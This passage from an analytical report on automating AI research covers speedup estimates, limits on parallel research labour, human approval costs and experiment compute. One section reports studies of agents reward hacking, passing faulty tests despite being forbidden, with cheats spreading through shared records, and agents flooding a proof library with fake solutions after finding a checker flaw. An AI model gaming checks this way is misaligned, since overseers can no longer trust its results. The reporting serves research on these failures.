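The assumption that AI helps only with coding pushes the estimate down instead. If AI also made the other half of the job 1.3 times as fast, the simple estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. Anthropic staff were informally reporting an uplift of about 12 by November, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). If σ is 0.5 and AI doesn't speed up the other half of the job, even instant coding could not produce an uplift above four. So if the staff are roughly right, either AI now speeds up a lot of work besides coding, or code replaces other work more easily than that value of σ implies.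 But the staff could easily be wrong. In METR's earlier trial, developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

None of these figures is the speedup in AI progress itself, which also depends on computing power for experiments.

### Lambert's "lossy self-improvement"

In *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) doubts that rapid progress on individual tasks will add up to an intelligence explosion. An explosion requires that models can keep improving themselves, that each generation brings a larger improvement than the one before, and that the process doesn't lose efficiency. Lambert expects AI to become central to AI development, but he also expects friction to undermine all three conditions. Progress would then look more like a straight line than an exponential curve.

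One source of friction is that the research AI can automate is too narrow. Agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error when predicting test text, but a model with a lower error isn't always more useful. The best researchers make many ideas work together and balance many measures at once. In post-training, which turns a pretrained model into a useful assistant or agent, Lambert estimates that more than 90% of the challenge is in the last 1% to 3% of performance, especially if the model must not get worse at other things. If people had to do all of that work, s would be 0.9, and infinitely fast agents would make post-training only about 1.1 times as fast.

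This is a serious objection to treating benchmark gains as research gains. It is a much weaker objection to predictions about what happens after full automation, because full automation by definition includes balancing many measures and getting the last 1%. Lambert's narrowness argument is then a reason to expect full automation later, after a long period of partial automation. Another of Lambert's concerns, that each advance makes the next one harder, still applies after full automation because it applies to any researcher.

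The strength of the reply also depends on which milestone a forecast uses. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts a "superhuman AI researcher", a milestone reached roughly when a company would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human researchers without any AI. A company could reach that point while its best people still had better taste than any model, if the models' numbers and speed made up for it. It could then either wait for a person's judgement or immediately accept a slightly worse one from a model, a choice that the 1/s formula leaves out. The faster the rest of the research became, the more progress the company would lose by waiting.

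### Human approval

A company or government may still require human approval after full automation, even though AI's weak taste, poor judgement and trouble with long projects will have disappeared by then. At OpenAI, people decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. OpenAI has also said that having reasons to automate research doesn't mean it should pursue rapid recursive self-improvement, and that whether it should depends on preserving human control and on informed democratic choices.

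Current agents already work within such limits. After Claude repaired and tested the broken pipeline at Anthropic, it asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix. There are also practical reasons for people to keep checking AI work. In October, OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model. The Rundown AI reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Mathematics has unusually strict standards of proof, and mistakes in a machine-written safety case could be harder to find.

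The amount of staff time that approval takes depends mainly on how often the company requires it. Suppose each of a million automated researchers asks for approval once a day and a person needs five minutes to respond. Responding to them all would take about 83,000 hours a day, the full working time of more than 10,000 people. A company with 2,000 research staff could respond to each automated researcher about once every five days, if its staff did nothing else.

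Requiring human approval only for the largest training runs would slow research far less. A three-day safety review adds about 3% to the length of a three-month run. But if automated researchers cut the same training to three days, the review would take as long as the run and halve the pace. Competing laboratories would then have a much stronger reason than they have today to shorten or drop the review, unless a law or an agreement held all of them to it.

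## How much a million researchers can do at the same time

If AI does all the research without waiting for human approval, a company that goes from 1,000 researchers to a million has a thousand times as much research labour (L), but it won't make progress a thousand times as fast. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, contrasts research with manufacturing. A company that doubles its workers, machines and land can make at least twice as many goods, because it can build a second factory exactly like the first. If it doubles its researchers and the second team repeats the first team's work, the duplicate discoveries are worth almost nothing.

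### Why output grows more slowly than headcount

If a laboratory has 1,000 ideas worth testing and each researcher picks one at random, a hundred researchers would test about 95 different ideas, and a thousand would test about 632. Ten thousand would test nearly all of them, but most would be repeating a colleague's work. The first tenfold increase in staff multiplies the number of different ideas tested by about 6.6, and the second by only about 1.6.

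A sensible laboratory would instead assign each idea to a different researcher. A thousand researchers could then test all the ideas in one round, and the other 999,000 would have little to do until the results led to new ideas.

Some research also has to happen in order. A team can't tune a new training method until it has a version that works, and it can't find out why the method fails in large models until it has seen the method fail there.

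The company then has to combine the researchers' results. Two changes that each cut the cost of training by 5% might cut it by only 6% together, and sometimes one change undoes the other. A thousand successful changes make about 500,000 pairs, so the company could test only a small fraction of the combinations. Each researcher also has more to read and more colleagues to keep up with as the staff grows.

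### The parallelization exponent

Economists usually sum up these losses in one number, the parallelization exponent (λ). Research output is proportional to L^λ, where L is the number of researchers. Doubling the number of researchers doubles output if λ is 1 and less than doubles it if λ is lower.

| λ | Output with twice as many researchers | Output with 1,000 times as many |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 1,000 times |
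| 0.7 | 1.6 times | 126 times |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 32 times |
| 0.4 | 1.3 times | 16 times |
| 0.3 | 1.2 times | 8 times |

Using an exponent of 0.7 instead of 0.3 multiplies the result by about 1.3 for a laboratory that doubles its staff, but by about 16 for one that grows from 1,000 researchers to a million.

The evidence for any particular value is thin. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland assume roughly 0.7 for a company that grows from 800 to 4,000 staff and 0.3 for one that grows from 4,000 to 200,000. They chose 0.3 to be cautious and did not measure it. In the comments, one participant used 0.4, which was about the harshest value they had heard of and which they believed came from studies of software engineering.

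The history of AI can't easily settle the question, because research gets harder over time as well as more crowded. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In this report's notation it is:

growth rate of A = constant × L^λ ÷ A^β

Here β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as algorithmic efficiency (A) rises. Suppose the number of researchers doubles every year while A keeps growing at the same percentage rate. If λ is 1, research must be getting twice as hard each year. If λ is 0.5, doubling the staff raises output by only 41%, so research must be getting 41% harder each year. Both values of λ fit the same history. Data from a period of steady growth is enough to estimate the ratio of λ to β, which matters for whether progress speeds up further progress,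 but not λ alone.

Figures from human organisations may also be too low when applied to copies of a model. A field that grows quickly has to hire less experienced people, so its output per person falls even if nobody duplicates anyone's work. A company that runs more copies of its best model avoids that problem. But no one has data on an organisation with a million researchers working on closely related problems, so any estimate has to extrapolate far beyond the sizes anyone has observed.

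Cunningham and colleagues write the model with a constant λ because that is the usual form, but they do not assume λ is constant. In a note for METR (2026), two of them describe the paper's parameter estimates as very loose and a first draft.

### Trammell's limit on usable effort

A constant λ, however low, implies that a company can go as fast as it likes if it has enough researchers. At λ = 0.3, working a thousand times as fast would take ten billion times as many researchers, but it would still be possible. Trammell thinks this is implausible and gives the example of a factory that makes robots. However many of today's engineers join the team, they can't double the factory's productivity in ten minutes. They have to find possible improvements, make them and test them, probably over several rounds. With an accurate simulator of the production line they could run many of the tests at once,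 but somebody would have to build the simulator first.

Trammell uses the term "parallelization technology" for anything that helps researchers divide up work, carry it out side by side and combine the results, such as Anthropic's system for running agents in teams. At any moment, the amount of useful research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for using them together. If a company has a million automated researchers but can use only 50,000 at once, another million would add nothing. Better tools might raise the limit to 100,000, but developing those tools is also research and is subject to the same limit.

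A company can't try everything at once, however many chips it has. Trammell considers a model with ten trillion one-bit parameters. It has 2^(10 trillion) possible settings, and storing them all with today's technology would take a structure so large that light would need vastly longer than the age of the universe to cross it. Researchers therefore have to choose what to try, and they choose better after seeing earlier results. Experiments also contain long chains of calculations that must run in order. Extra chips mostly let a company run more chains side by side, without making each one shorter.

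What happens after full automation then depends on how quickly the limit rises. Trammell considers three cases:

- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the effective research workforce grows, the limit doesn't matter and the standard models hold.
- If it improves more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than technology in general, an intelligence explosion still happens, but it takes longer.
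- If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the rate of progress without making it keep accelerating.

The argument is a valid objection to models that assume λ stays the same at every scale, but it doesn't show where the limit is. Trammell still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion, and thinks the limit has rarely mattered in the past because a shortage of researchers usually held back progress more. Replacing people with machines could also cause a large one-time increase in how many researchers can work together. If that increase is large enough for millions of copies, the limit might have little effect during the first months after full automation, when the workforce is growing fastest.

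Trammell proposes an experiment in which researchers give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed period and measure how much progress each group makes. Trammell suggests having them make NanoGPT, a small language model, faster to train. Because every group would start from the same point, researchers could distinguish the inefficiency of working in parallel from the growing difficulty of the problem. They could also see at what size new agents start repeating work or getting in each other's way, and whether better coordination tools raise that size.

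### What people and agents achieved on NanoGPT

Programmers have competed since May 2024 in a public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun. The goal is to train a language model with 124 million parameters to a fixed level of accuracy on web text as fast as possible, using eight H100 chips. Contributors have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR (2026) noted in April that four of the recent contributions came from AI agents.

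METR estimated how much work the human progress had taken. It interviewed two prolific contributors about six of their records and asked an AI model to estimate the effort behind the other records from the code. It estimated that contributors spent about 1,650 hours in total, less than one person's working year. Since early 2025, each further 1% reduction in training time had taken very roughly 16 hours, or $2,500 at $150 an hour. Contributors spent much of that time on ideas that failed. METR thinks the estimate is probably too low because it leaves out much of the background reading and discussion that led to the ideas.

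METR then compared these costs with those of agents by measuring an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people and an agent would make equal progress. The agent is better value only below that budget. METR started the agents from a record set in March 2026 and gave each one up to $10,000 for computing and up to five days to work. Claude Opus 4.8 had an expenditure horizon of about $3,300, and GPT-5.5 had one of about $2,300. Two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, made no real progress and mistook random variation in training times for improvements.

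| Model | Reduction in training time after rechecking | Expenditure horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | about 1.5% | $3,300 |
| GPT-5.5 | about 1% | $2,300 |
| GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 | none | $0 |

These gains equal those from one or two human contributions. GPT-5.5 wrote about 650 versions of the program, most of which rearranged the same few settings. The contest's maintainer called the agents' changes "mostly fiddling with knobs", but liked GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data best. The maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's.

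METR compares improvements to apples on a tree to explain why a company couldn't double its gain by running a cheap agent twice. An agent that can reach only the low branches quickly picks all the apples there, leaving none for a second copy. People can still make progress because they can reach higher. On this account, a thousand copies of Opus 4.8 would add little to what one copy found.

METR's runs didn't test that directly, because each used one agent for longer rather than many agents at once, so they provide little evidence about λ. Their cost figures may also be too pessimistic, since experiments made up 70% to 90% of most runs' costs and METR thinks its agents ran them wastefully. Companies have released stronger models since then. Full automation, by definition, requires agents that can reach as high as people can, so the apple-picking problem is mainly a limit on today's agents,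 whereas Trammell's limit applies to researchers of any ability.

### Where copies differ from people

Copies of a model should be much easier to organise than people. Trammell points out that new copies don't need years of education, because they can start with the same weights (the model's trained parameters) and background information, and that they can share code and experiment logs. They also won't leave to found a competitor, so what they learn stays in the company.

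Copies of an AI researcher tend to think alike, so if one overlooks an explanation or favours a bad approach, the others probably will too. In Trammell's example, a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than Einstein and Bohr did.

A standard formula from statistics gives a sense of how costly this could be. Suppose a company asks n copies to predict whether an experiment will work and averages their answers. If ρ is the correlation between any two copies' errors, the average is only as accurate as the average of this many independent predictions:

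n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

A million copies are worth just under ten independent forecasters if ρ is 0.1, and only about a hundred if ρ is 0.01. The formula applies to pooling judgements on the same question, not to copies carrying out different tasks, such as writing a thousand separate programs. Correlated errors would therefore hurt the choice of research directions much more than the work of pursuing them.

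Companies could reduce the correlation by giving copies different instructions, letting them learn from different experiences, or training several models in different ways. Trammell expects AI teams to eventually become more diverse than human ones, because neural networks are easier to alter than brains. But today's methods produce less variety than that. In METR's test, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, models from rival companies, both tried to keep training past the planned end and proposed tricks fitted too closely to the exact accuracy target.

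### How cheating can spread through shared work

Shared records save researchers from repeating each other's work, but they also spread bad methods. Anthropic has begun to study how agents interact but is still very uncertain about what happens when very large numbers of them do.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to study how reward hacking spreads. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed. He forbade them to write code to get around the tests and told them to report any problem they couldn't solve. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams whose members could see each other's submissions, 94% of agents cheated after the shared record showed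 a teammate's cheat as accepted, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work.

Catching the cheat did not always stop later agents from cheating. An AI reviewer checked the submissions and approved only one of 172 cheats. But 59 of the 172 agents that then saw these cheats in the record, almost all marked as rejected, went on to cheat. One likely reason is that they could still learn from the rejected code how to pass the test.

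Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheat in each network. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, while the others cheated 2% of the time. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share after three rounds was only 12%. Warnings worked much better before a cheat had been accepted. In smaller teams, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning if the record showed the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% if the cheat had no label.

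Something similar happened in a setting closer to research. tbreak, a technology site, reports that Google DeepMind set 100 Gemini 3.1 Pro agents to work on 71 unproved mathematical statements. One agent found a flaw in the program that checked their proofs, and within 27 minutes fake solutions had spread through a shared library to every problem still open. Some of the other agents audited the fakes, warned their peers and refused to continue, without human prompting.

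In an automated laboratory, a false result would waste the work of every copy that built on it, as well as the work that produced it. A larger laboratory is also more likely to include a researcher who starts cheating without seeing anyone else do it. If one researcher in 10,000 did so, a million researchers would include 100 cheats.

But the 94% figure is a poor guide to how often this would happen. Most of Vaid's agents ran on one model, GPT-5.6-luna, and every task had a faulty test that agents could pass only by cheating. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. On the second problem in the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. The spread of cheating seems to depend heavily on the model and the task, and companies could reduce it. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, and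 giving honest agents a way to warn the team before that. More checking would leave fewer researchers for new work, but a company with a million researchers could spare many of them as reviewers.

### Fewer but faster researchers

A company can avoid much of the parallel penalty by running fewer copies at higher speed. A researcher who thinks 50 times as fast finishes a chain of steps 50 times as quickly, as long as no step waits for an experiment. At λ = 0.4, having 50 times as many researchers only multiplies output by about five.

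The choice between many slow copies and a few fast ones therefore depends on λ. In the AI 2027 example, the same chips could run either 440,000 copies or 1,000 copies that each worked 30 times as fast. The slow copies would produce far more text. But if research output is proportional to speed and to the number of copies raised to the power λ, the fast copies would achieve more whenever λ is below about 0.56. At λ = 0.5 they would achieve about 40% more, while at λ = 0.7 the slow copies would achieve more than twice as much. If Trammell is right that extra copies eventually become useless, the case for speed is even stronger.

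Greenblatt and Lifland's thought experiment combines speed, numbers and ability. Their post, mainly Greenblatt's work, compares three imaginary companies that use the same total computing power.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | median at a frontier company | like today's frontier companies after rapid hiring | like the world's 100 best |
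| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Chips × years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company a few years from now. AutomatedCorp is the same company after full automation, when 200,000 copies that each think 50 times as fast as a person would experience 50 years of work in one calendar year. The drop in labour from NormalCorp to SlowCorp is roughly as large as the gain from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieved in its week. Greenblatt argues that if losing that much labour would slow research at least tenfold, gaining as much should speed it up at least tenfold. Greenblatt's best guess is a 20-fold speedup.

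The staff numbers account for the parallel penalty. SlowCorp has a fifth of NormalCorp's staff, while AutomatedCorp has 50 times NormalCorp's, because Greenblatt assumes that λ falls as the staff grows, so each step up in headcount multiplies output by about three. Combined with the 50-fold gain in speed, this would give AutomatedCorp about 160 times as much effective labour as NormalCorp, before allowing for its staff's greater ability. The guess of a 20-fold speedup is much lower, presumably because the total computing power for experiments hasn't grown.

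This is a more careful version of Chan and colleagues' question about what would happen with a tenth as many researchers. It shows that people who expect a large loss from slower staff but hardly any gain from faster ones need to explain why today's research happens to be near the point where extra labour stops helping. Greenblatt imagines aliens who are 50 times slower than people and have our median level of talent. Becoming like us would be their equivalent of automation, and they could argue in the same way that it wouldn't help much.

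The two steps might differ partly because companies have already balanced their spending on staff and chips. Similarly, a wheat farm that loses 99% of its water will grow much less wheat, but one that gets 100 times as much water won't grow much more. Greenblatt doubts this matters much, because the computing power used in AI research grew more than ten-million-fold between 2012 and 2025 without making either chips or researchers useless.

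In what may be the best reply, a commenter argued that that growth happened gradually and researchers changed their methods along the way. SlowCorp gets 625,000 chips for each researcher all at once, with methods designed for plentiful staff and scarce chips. It couldn't finish a normal training run in a week. In a world that had always worked under those conditions, companies would have learned to train models in a day and to automate the choice of settings, so SlowCorp would do much better than in the thought experiment. The fair comparison is with a SlowCorp that had adapted in this way, but the commenter had no idea how fast it would be. If SlowCorp loses less than Greenblatt supposes, the argument gives less reason to expect a large gain from automation.

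Another commenter accepted the basic argument but thought a tenfold speedup more likely than a 20-fold one, because a thousand AI research groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times. Greenblatt's scenario avoids part of this concern by assuming that companies have already stopped copies from thinking alike. Someone else suggested replacing the competing intuitions with simple models of which discoveries depend on which. A large workforce could make many discoveries at once if most are independent, but extra researchers would help little if most form long chains. A defender of the post doubted that such models would add much beyond looking at how many projects AI companies already run in parallel.

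## Computing power for experiments

A million researchers could think of new ideas much faster than a company could test them. AI research depends on tests because theory rarely predicts whether a change will improve a language model. For example, researchers long disagreed about where to put the transformer's normalisation layers, which keep the numbers passing through the network within a workable range. The original design put them after each block of calculation, and other researchers later moved them in front. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, note that the field took nearly three years to settle on the newer placement. During that time, an influential study found that the older placement worked better for machine translation with plentiful data.

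Changes that work separately also need testing together. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured how much computing power each of several well-known improvements saved. Multiplying the separate savings predicted that a model with all the improvements would need 21.7 times less computing power, but a model trained with all of them needed only 7.9 times less.

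### How many experiments the chips allow

The number of experiments a company can run in a year depends on their size:

experiments per year = K ÷ (f × T)

If a company's yearly compute for experiments is nine times what it uses for its final training run, it can run 900 near-frontier experiments a year, each using 1% of the final run's compute, or 9,000 smaller ones at 0.1%. A thousand researchers could each run nine of the smaller experiments a year, but a million researchers would have only one for every 111 of them, or one near-frontier experiment for every 1,111.

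The number of ideas tested would be even lower, because each test also needs a run without the change, and researchers often repeat runs to check that the difference isn't due to chance.

The time that experiments take also matters. If the final run uses 100,000 chips for 90 days, nine times as much computing power for experiments would keep about 222,000 chips busy all year. A near-frontier experiment could take 10,000 of those chips for nine days. The company could run 22 such experiments at once, in about 40 rounds a year, and learn from the results of each round.

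The same computing power would allow many more experiments if each were much smaller. If researchers increase a model's parameters and training text in proportion, the computing power needed to train it grows with the square of its size. An experiment with 1% of the final run's computing power can therefore train a model with a tenth as many parameters. If each of the million researchers gets one run a month, or 12 million runs a year, each run can use about three-quarters of a millionth of the final run's computing power. For a final model with a trillion parameters, that is enough to train one with almost 900 million, which is larger than any model in Lourie and colleagues' study. The million researchers could therefore run many small experiments but very few large ones.

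### What developers spend on experiments

The ratio of nine to one comes from Epoch AI's estimate of how OpenAI divided its computing budget in 2024. Press reports, based on documents OpenAI had shown investors, put OpenAI's spending at $3 billion for training and $1.8 billion for running models. They also listed $1 billion for research, which was one year's share of a cost OpenAI was spreading over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, so it estimated the full research cost at $2 billion and the total for research and development at $5 billion.

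Epoch AI then estimated what OpenAI had spent on the final training runs of models it released or announced between spring 2024 and spring 2025. For GPT-4.5, it used satellite images and other evidence about the data centre to estimate that 40,000 to 100,000 H100s had run for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. Multiplying the middles of those ranges gives $400 million to $500 million. For the other models, Epoch AI estimated the number of operations and converted it to dollars. The total, most of it for GPT-4.5, came to about $500 million, a tenth of the R&D spending.

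The other nine-tenths paid for experiments, but also for generating training data and for training models that OpenAI never released. The investor documents dated from September 2024, so their figures for the last months of the year were projections. But even if the final runs had cost twice as much as Epoch AI estimates, four-fifths of the R&D spending would still have gone to other work.

Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, published their spending when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared those figures with estimates of what it had cost to train the companies' released models. Final runs accounted for 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. A company behind the frontier might need fewer experiments, since it can copy what has worked elsewhere, and final runs would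 then take a larger share of its spending. MiniMax's share fits that idea better than Z.ai's, but it is uncertain because about 40% of MiniMax's estimated training cost comes from one video model that could have cost between $5 million and $51 million.

The best records come from Olmo 3, an open project at the Allen Institute for AI whose developers counted the hours their chips worked. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, report that 6.85 million of 8.34 million chip-hours, or 82.2%, went to development, including failed runs and searches for good settings. The share was 68.5% for pretraining and 97.5% for mid-training, a later stage that uses carefully chosen data. Development took only about half of the chip-hours for the institute's earlier models, which had fewer training stages.

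| Developer | Share of R&D computing outside final runs | Other work for each unit of final training | Measured in |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 90.4% | 9.4 | dollars |
| Z.ai, 2024–25 | 87.7% | 7.1 | dollars |
| Olmo 3 | 82.2% | 4.6 | chip-hours |
| MiniMax, 2024–25 | 77.4% | 3.4 | dollars |

At MiniMax's ratio, the worked example would allow 340 near-frontier experiments a year instead of 900. Even the chip-hours may overstate the amount of computation done in experiments. Denain and Wu point out that chips sit idle more often during research, between runs or after a job fails, than during a final run.

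The Swiss project behind *Apertus 1.5* (2026) was allocated nine million chip-hours and used about two million in logged production runs. The remainder includes experiments, but also post-training, evaluation and some unlogged training. In *Open LLM Projects Should Allocate More Compute for Data Than Training*, Idahl criticizes most open projects for putting the vast majority of their computing power into training runs. This is consistent with the Olmo figures, because Idahl contrasts training with work on data, and most of Olmo's development also consisted of training runs. Idahl cites efficiency gains of six to nine times from better data and argues that projects should spend at least 80% of their development compute on data.

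### When small experiments predict large ones

Researchers often use small models to predict large ones by means of a scaling law, a formula for a model's loss, which is its average error when predicting text. The usual form is:

loss = floor + a ÷ p^m + b ÷ d^n

Here p is the number of parameters and d is the amount of training text. The floor is the loss that would remain however large the model and its data became. Researchers train small models to estimate the floor and the constants a, b, m and n, then calculate the loss of a model they haven't trained. They can also fit a separate law to each of two designs and predict which will be better at full size.

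Many researchers consider these laws unreliable for models below about 100 million parameters. Lourie and colleagues at Meta and New York University found that the main problem was poor tuning of hyperparameters, the settings researchers choose before training. One example is the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the model. The team fitted laws to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and checked the predictions on models with up to 268 million. They couldn't fit a reliable law when they tried four or 16 combinations of settings at each size, but they got a rough law with 64 combinations and an accurate one with 256.

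Small models need this much tuning because fewer settings work well for them. At four million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen combinations of settings came close to the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. But small models need so little computing power that 65,536 runs with four million parameters use only as much as one run with a billion.

Lourie and colleagues tested their method on the old question of where to place normalisation layers. They trained about 1,500 models, using about as much compute in total as a handful of billion-parameter runs, and found that the newer placement was better, which is the accepted answer today. This is promising for automated research, because a company with a million automated researchers could easily tune every small experiment this thoroughly. But Lourie and colleagues already knew the answer, and their data were ambiguous. The newer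 placement stayed ahead if they assumed that both designs had the same floor, but if they let each design have its own, the older placement appeared to win eventually, at sizes they hadn't tested.

They concluded that laws derived from small models are trustworthy only near the sizes that researchers have measured. Their own laws predicted well across about one order of magnitude, but a trillion-parameter model would be nearly four orders of magnitude larger than their 134-million-parameter models.

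Small experiments are a poorer guide to changes in training data than to changes in model design. Models that reach the same loss on the same data tend to have the same abilities, so a researcher can compare two designs by their loss alone. This doesn't work when the data differs, because a model trained on simple, repetitive text could have a very low loss and few useful skills. Testing the skills directly doesn't always help, because small models may not have them yet. *Signal and Noise* (2025) notes that on some benchmarks, models do no better than guessing until developers train them with a lot of computing power. Even so, developers routinely use small models to choose data for large ones.

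The best choice of data can change even between two small models. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026), models with 35 million parameters learned more from 36 passes through Wikipedia-based text than from 24. At 80 million parameters, 24 passes were better, so a company that had tested only the smaller model would have made the wrong choice for the larger one.

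### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues argue that the most valuable algorithmic improvements of the past decade were also the hardest to judge from small tests. To explain an estimate by Ho and colleagues that algorithmic efficiency (A) rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, they took a small modern transformer and replaced its components, one at a time, with older versions. Most of the newer components reduced the computing power needed by less than a factor of two, and all of them together reduced it by less than a factor of ten.

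Next they compared transformers with LSTMs, the networks that most language models used before 2017. They trained both kinds at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the transformers and 20.5 million for the LSTMs. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as a transformer to reach an easy target for loss, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. If the trend continued up to the computing power of a 2023 model, an LSTM would need 352 times as much as a transformer.

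A second improvement that depended on scale was a better way of dividing computing power between a larger model and more text. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended putting most of any increase into a larger model. Two years later, researchers at Google DeepMind found that developers should increase both equally, a rule named after their model Chinchilla. Gundlach and colleagues calculated that the Chinchilla rule made almost no difference at small scale but reduced the computing power needed at 2023 scale by a factor of 3.7, compared with a factor of 2.6 for everything else they counted.

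Multiplied together, these savings come to about 3,360-fold. The transformer and the Chinchilla rule account for 88% of this, measured in orders of magnitude. At a scale around a million times smaller, the total gain could be as low as 20-fold.

The 352 is the least certain of these numbers because it comes from extending a trend in tiny models across several orders of magnitude of computing power. Gundlach and colleagues mainly tuned the learning rate, and they acknowledge that LSTMs might scale better with more thorough tuning. Lourie and colleagues' results make that a serious concern. However, the two large improvements still accounted for most of the gain when Gundlach and colleagues made the difference in scaling 25% larger or smaller. Ho and colleagues' estimate is also 6.5 times Gundlach and colleagues' total, and better data might explain part of the gap. Gundlach and colleagues'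 study stops in 2023, before companies began training models heavily on reasoning.

If Gundlach and colleagues are right, some of the past growth in A came from growth in training compute. The transformer became more valuable each year because companies trained larger models, even when nobody improved its design. A million researchers with a fixed supply of chips would not get that kind of gain. They might also reject an idea as valuable as the transformer because its advantage looked modest in a small test.

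But researchers might be able to avoid that mistake by testing each idea at several small sizes and saving their large experiments for ideas whose advantage grows with size. In these experiments, the transformer's lead grew from 7.9 to 29 times even though all the models had fewer than 30 million parameters.

Many useful ideas also took little computing power to develop. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examined 36 improvements used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half took no more operations to develop than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. The experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, which eight H100s could do in about five hours at 30% utilisation.

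These figures understate the computing power the research required. Barnett counted only the experiments in the paper that introduced each improvement, so the totals leave out failed attempts and the later work that showed the idea still helped in large models. Most of the transformer's value became clear in that later work. Among improvements that took a significant amount of computing power, the amount also grew about 2.5-fold a year, which may be partly because researchers had more chips to use.

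### Getting more from each experiment

With over a hundred researchers for every small experiment, a company could plan and analyse each experiment far more carefully than people do today. Some of the gains would come from simple planning. For example, testing ten ideas takes 20 runs if each idea has its own baseline run, but only 11 if they all share one.

Stopping weak experiments early could save more computing power. If researchers check every run after a tenth of its planned length and continue only the most promising fifth, the average run uses 28% of its planned computing power, so the same chips can test 3.6 times as many ideas. However, this could eliminate good methods that learn steadily but overtake their rivals only near the end.

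If bugs spoil a quarter of a company's experiments, eliminating them would produce a third more useful results with the same computing power. The gain would be larger if the company also eliminated experiments that were coded correctly but designed to answer the wrong question. Automated researchers could have dozens of colleagues review each plan before running it.

Faster code lets researchers run more experiments on the same chips. A quarter of the improvements in Barnett's list needed almost no experiment compute, mostly because they did the same mathematics more efficiently. Researchers can check such a change with a few short runs, without training a whole model. However, a company that already reaches 30% utilisation could raise its output at most 3.3-fold by keeping its chips fully busy. Some capacity is certainly going unused. In one stage of Olmo 3's training, the chips that trained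 the model on answers generated by other chips spent about 75% of their time waiting for those answers, even after the developers had put a lot of engineering effort into that stage.

Theory can sometimes replace experiments. A mathematical analysis of how training begins settled the dispute over normalisation layers. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the benefit of the Chinchilla rule from published formulas, without training any models for it. Such cases seem to be rare, and they usually depend on measurements from earlier experiments.

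If early stopping gave 3.6 times as many results, fewer bugs 1.3 times as many and faster code twice as many, the company would get about nine times as many results from the same chips. Moving from 1% experiments to 0.1% experiments would add another factor of ten, but the answers would be less reliable. These gains are large but smaller than the thousandfold growth in research labour, so the value of the rest of that labour depends on whether thinking can replace experiments.

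### What five researchers expected

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies about how much they could achieve with abundant labour and ordinary computing power. In the scenario, 30 AI copies replace each employee. Each copy has that employee's skills but thinks 30 times as fast, so the company has 900 times as much research labour. The computing power for experiments and training keeps growing at its usual rate, and the copies run on additional chips.

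The researchers estimated how much faster AI would progress overall, and how much faster experimental work would go with particular improvements.

| Researcher | Overall progress | No bugs | Better design | Smaller tests where possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5–3 times | 1.3 times | 1.15 times | 1.05 times |
| 2 | 3.3 times | 1.5–2 times | less than from fixing bugs | more than from fixing bugs |
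| 3 | 20 times | 2–5 times | 2–4 times | 10 times |
| 4 | 2.5–10 times | 2–5 times | 2–5 times | "massively speeds things up" |
| 5 | 3–10 times | 1.05 times | 1.1–1.15 times | 1.15–1.2 times |

Most of the researchers said the main limit was the time it takes to run experiments. One said jobs were already backed up waiting for chips, so more labour would not help enormously. Another expected the company to use up the readily available improvements and then get diminishing returns unless its computing power also grew. A more optimistic researcher thought another discovery like the transformer was likely within three to ten years, and that abundant labour would greatly speed up the search for it.

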